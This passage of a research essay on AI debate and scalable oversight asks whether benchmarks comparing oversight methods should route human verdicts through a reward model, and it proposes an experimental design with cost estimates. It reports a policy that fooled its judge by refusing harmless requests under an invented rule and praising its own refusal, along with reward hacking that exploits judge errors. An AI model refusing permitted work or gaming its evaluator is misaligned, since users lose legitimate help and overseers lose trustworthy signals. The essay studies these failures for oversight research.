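2. People cannot judge every answer that a policy writes during training.
3. A model must therefore learn from a limited number of human verdicts and score the other answers.
4. That model can lose or distort whatever the oversight method added to the verdicts.

If all four are true, a benchmark without a reward model could favour a method whose advantage never reaches the policy.

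### How many verdicts training needs

Training requires too many verdicts for people to judge every answer. In the debate training on MATH problems, each step used 64 questions with eight debates on each, so the judge gave 512 verdicts per step, or 51,200 in 100 steps.

Studies with human judges are far smaller. In one of the most recent, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), each participant read one debate about a detective story and named the culprit. The table shows how many training steps each study's verdicts would cover.

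| Study | What people judged | Verdicts | Training steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Debates between people | 154 | 0.3 |
| Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues | Debates between models | 369 | 0.7 |
| Khan and colleagues | Debates and other protocols | 953 | 1.9 |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | Answers argued for by GPT-4 | 5,088 | 9.9 |

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues paid $4.50 for a session they expected to last 15 minutes. At that rate, 51,200 human verdicts would take 12,800 hours and cost $230,400 before bonuses, whereas the MATH run cost about $250 with a model as judge. Each training step would also have to wait more than two and a half hours for verdicts with 50 people judging at once.

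If developers used verdicts directly as rewards, each new training run would need another 51,200 of them, because a verdict applies to one answer that one policy wrote at one point in training. People have produced larger sets of labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), for example, used a dataset of 92,000 human comparisons between summaries. But those summaries were short, and developers can reuse the comparisons in any number of training runs.

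Better debate protocols can reduce the human work per debate. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debaters predict human judgments themselves, and training needs people only to answer the verifier's questions. Even one question per debate would mean 51,200 questions in the MATH run.

Irving and colleagues included a reward model in their original proposal for this reason. They also suggested checking it by showing the same debates to the reward model and to people and measuring how closely their verdicts match. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael likewise says that scaling up requires an AI model of the overseer. Michael considers this reasonable where overseers can share a standard, such as norms for truthfulness, and harder where people want different things.

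### What a reward model does to the verdicts

Lee and colleagues used AI feedback to train a small model to summarise Reddit posts, both with and without a reward model. In one version, a labelling model of the same size compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned from these comparisons. In the other, the labelling model rated each new summary from 1 to 10 during training, and the policy's reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

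Human annotators preferred the policy trained on direct ratings to the starting model 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained with a reward model. When they compared summaries from the two policies, they preferred those from the directly trained policy 60% of the time. Adjusting for length lowered the three figures to 65%, 59% and 56%, respectively.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have lost some of the labelling model's knowledge, and that it may have become outdated as the policy's summaries grew less like those the reward model was trained on. But the two versions also used different kinds of judgment from the labelling model, and this small model was bad at comparisons. When the experimenters swapped the order of two summaries, it chose the same position 56% of the time. They averaged over both orders to reduce this bias, but the remaining preferences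 may have been weak. The experiment therefore shows that direct reward can work better, but not how much of the difference the reward model caused.

Their other results follow labels through to the policy. All the percentages below except those in the last column measure agreement with human preferences.

| Source of the labels | Labels | Reward model | Policy preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
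| People | – | 79.3% | 73% |
| Large model, detailed prompt and reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% |
| Large model, basic prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | Less often than with the detailed prompt |
| Small model | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% |

The detailed prompt gave better labels and a better policy than the basic one, but a less accurate reward model. Choosing between the prompts by reward model accuracy would therefore have led to the worse policy. The comparison covers only one pair of policies, and the experimenters tested the labels and the reward models on different examples. Still, the result is consistent with the weak correlations other studies found between reward model accuracy and policy quality, and Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model should ultimately be judged by the policy it trains.

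A reward model can also improve on its labels. A model trained on thousands of judges' verdicts can average out many of their random mistakes, but it cannot average out mistakes that most judges share. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues produced such shared mistakes by rewriting one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim that anchored the judge's view. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The effect in ordinary debates may be smaller, because they kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges.

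A reward model trained on such verdicts could easily learn to reward jargon or length, which are much easier to detect than a wrong conclusion. The policy could then use them on every question. A benchmark that simulates human error by flipping verdicts at random would miss this problem.

### The case for leaving it out

The argument against including a reward model is that the comparison of oversight methods would then depend on how that model was built. The methods differ in the verdicts they produce, but how well a reward model learns from those verdicts depends on its size, its training data and the form of its scores. Using the verdicts directly as the reward avoids these choices.

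The recipe can matter a lot. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models from the same small Llama model on the same preference data. One gave each answer a numerical score. The other, a generative reward model, wrote an assessment of two answers and then named the better one. The generative model ranked answers much better, but most of this advantage disappeared when the two models were used to train policies.

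Wang, Zhu and colleagues blame the way they had turned the model's judgments into rewards, which was to use the probability that it would pick a given answer as better. After the model writes its reasons, the probability of its choice is often close to 1, so it is a poor measure of how much better that answer is. They then had the model compare the policy's sampled answers with each other, and rewarded each answer according to how many others it beat. With this method, the policy scored 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, compared with 35.8% with the probability method.

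That 5.5-point difference comes from a choice unrelated to any oversight method. Debate raised peak accuracy by about two points in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, although the tests are too different for a close comparison. The better recipe is not always the same, since showing the judge two solutions at once led to faster reward hacking in their work.

These results support the worry about reward model recipes, but they also show that an oversight method can produce better judgments and lose that advantage once a reward model is trained on them. Leaving out the reward model makes the experiment cleaner, but developers who have to use one would still face this problem. It would be better to test each oversight method with at least two reward model recipes and check whether the ranking of the methods changes.

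### When the judge is a reward model

Current practice makes the two options harder to separate. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), developers first prompted language models to act as judges, then trained them on examples and preferences, and more recently trained them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. *RLBFF* (2025) describes both numerical and generative reward models trained on human feedback. Its generative model answers yes or no, and the probabilities of those words determine the policy's reward.

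During policy training, a reward model does the same job as a judge whose verdicts serve directly as rewards. A judge trained on human verdicts, such as Arnesen and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, is itself a learned reward model. It has to generalise from a limited number of verdicts to answers that nobody has judged, and it can become outdated as the policy changes.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, used a publicly available model as the judge and did not train it on debate verdicts. A developer who plans to do the same does not need a separate reward model, and the first premise of the argument for including one does not apply. The developer would still want to compare the model's verdicts with those of trusted people, but could do this with a small sample.

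The reward model's input may matter more than its name, because debate might keep its advantage with one kind of input and lose it with another. If the reward model is given only the answer, training needs no further debates after developers have collected the labels, but the model must detect errors without a critic's help. In the lease example, it would have to detect that clause 31 suspends clause 14. If it is also given the debate, as Irving and colleagues intended, the critic can keep pointing out errors and adapt to the policy, but every new answer needs a new debate.

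### A proposed design

None of the experiments described so far compares oversight methods both with direct reward and through a reward model. The closest is Liu and colleagues' study of judges trained on about 164,000 gold-standard labels, but it neither trained a policy directly on the gold standard's ratings nor compared oversight methods. Its gold standard was also unreliable. One policy fooled it by refusing harmless requests, citing an invented rule against them, and then praising its own refusal.

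The following design is a proposal with illustrative numbers. It uses problems that have an answer key and that the policy can still get better at solving. The judge is a weaker, frozen model, so researchers can collect as many verdicts as they need.

| What the judge reads | Where the reward comes from |
|---|---|
| Answer | Each verdict directly |
| Answer | Reward model trained on 5,000 verdicts |
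| Answer and debate | Each verdict directly |
| Answer and debate | Reward model trained on 5,000 verdicts that reads only answers |
| Answer and debate | Reward model trained on 5,000 verdicts that reads answers and debates |

Random-reward and ground-truth runs serve as controls. The budget of 5,000 judgments is about the number in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, so people could realistically supply that many. The reward model starts from the same model as the policy and learns only from the judge's verdicts, not from the answer key. Similarly, Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed in their image experiment because training it alongside the debaters would have meant assuming knowledge of the truth.

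A direct-reward run of 100 steps uses 51,200 verdicts, about ten times the reward model's budget of 5,000. If the policy trained through the reward model does worse, a shortage of labels might be the cause. Researchers can test this by training another reward model on 51,200 verdicts. They can also keep the total at 5,000 but collect half of the verdicts midway through the policy's training, on its current answers. If the policy then does better, the original reward model had probably become outdated.

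The benchmark should follow all runs as optimisation increases, for example after 0, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps. At each point, researchers sample new answers from the current policy and measure:

- how often the judge accepts correct and wrong answers to the same question;
- how well the reward model's scores match the judge's verdicts and the answer key;
- how accurate the policy is on questions kept out of training.

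New answers are essential, because Liu and colleagues' test on existing answers could not show which judges would lead to reward hacking. The researchers should also choose the main point of comparison before they see any results.

The central figure is debate's gain over the unaided judge, calculated once with direct reward and once with a reward model. Suppose direct reward gives 70% accuracy without debate and 73% with it, while the reward models give 69% and 69.5%. The gain from debate is then 3 points with direct reward but only 0.5 with a reward model, a loss of 2.5 points. Reporting both gains is safer than reporting the second as a fraction of the first, because that fraction becomes unstable when the direct gain is small.

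### What the results would mean

| Debate helps with direct reward | Debate helps through a reward model | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The reward model preserves at least part of the gain |
| Yes | No | The verdicts can improve the policy, but the reward model loses what debate added |
| No | Yes | The reward model may average out random errors, or the policy may exploit the direct judge sooner |
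| No | No | Debate does not help on this task, or the task leaves too little room for improvement |

The ground-truth run can distinguish between the two explanations in the last row.

When debate helps only with direct reward, the additional runs can narrow down the cause. If the gain returns once the reward model reads debates, the critic's arguments contained something that the reward model could not learn to recognise from answers alone. If more labels restore the gain, the label budget was too small. If none of the changes helps, the problem may be the recipe, and researchers should try another before attributing the failure to debate.

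Measurements during training can show whether the policy is exploiting the reward model's own errors or errors it shares with the judge. If the reward model stops agreeing with the judge while the judge remains accurate, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model. If the two keep agreeing but both become less accurate, the policy has probably found errors they share. A benchmark that reported only the policy's final accuracy could not distinguish these cases, which need different remedies. New labels from the same judge can correct a reward model's own errors, but not errors it learned from the judge.

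### What it would cost

At the price of the MATH experiment, a run of 400 steps would cost about $1,000. Each condition would need several runs, because the loss in the example is a difference between two differences, so it includes the random variation of four averages. If the accuracy of identical runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a loss of 2.5 points four times out of five takes about 12 runs per condition, or about $48,000 for the four conditions. Five runs each of the debate-reading reward model and the two controls would add $15,000. The runs with more or newer labels would cost extra, as would larger policies.

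Training the reward models should add less compute than training the policies. Judging by the hardware and times that Liu and colleagues report, training one reasoning judge took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, compared with about 7,700 for a policy trained with it. A reward model trained on only 5,000 labels should need much less compute than that judge.

At the rate Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues paid, 5,000 human verdicts would cost $22,500 per oversight method. All 12 runs could use the same verdicts, but each should train its own reward model on a different resample of them, so that one unusual reward model does not affect every result. Rewarding the policies directly with human verdicts would cost about $2.8 million for 12 runs of only 100 steps. A human version of the benchmark would therefore have to leave out direct reward and rely on the model-judge version to estimate the loss from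 using a reward model. People could still check the reward model during training, at $2,250 for every 500 new verdicts.

Researchers could save money by measuring the agent score difference first and dropping methods under which lying scores higher than honesty. They could then run the direct-reward conditions before deciding whether to run the others. A team that plans to use an existing model as its judge, without further training, could stop there. A team that plans to train on human verdicts also needs the reward model runs, even for a method that showed no gain with direct reward, because averaging out the judge's random errors might reveal a gain.
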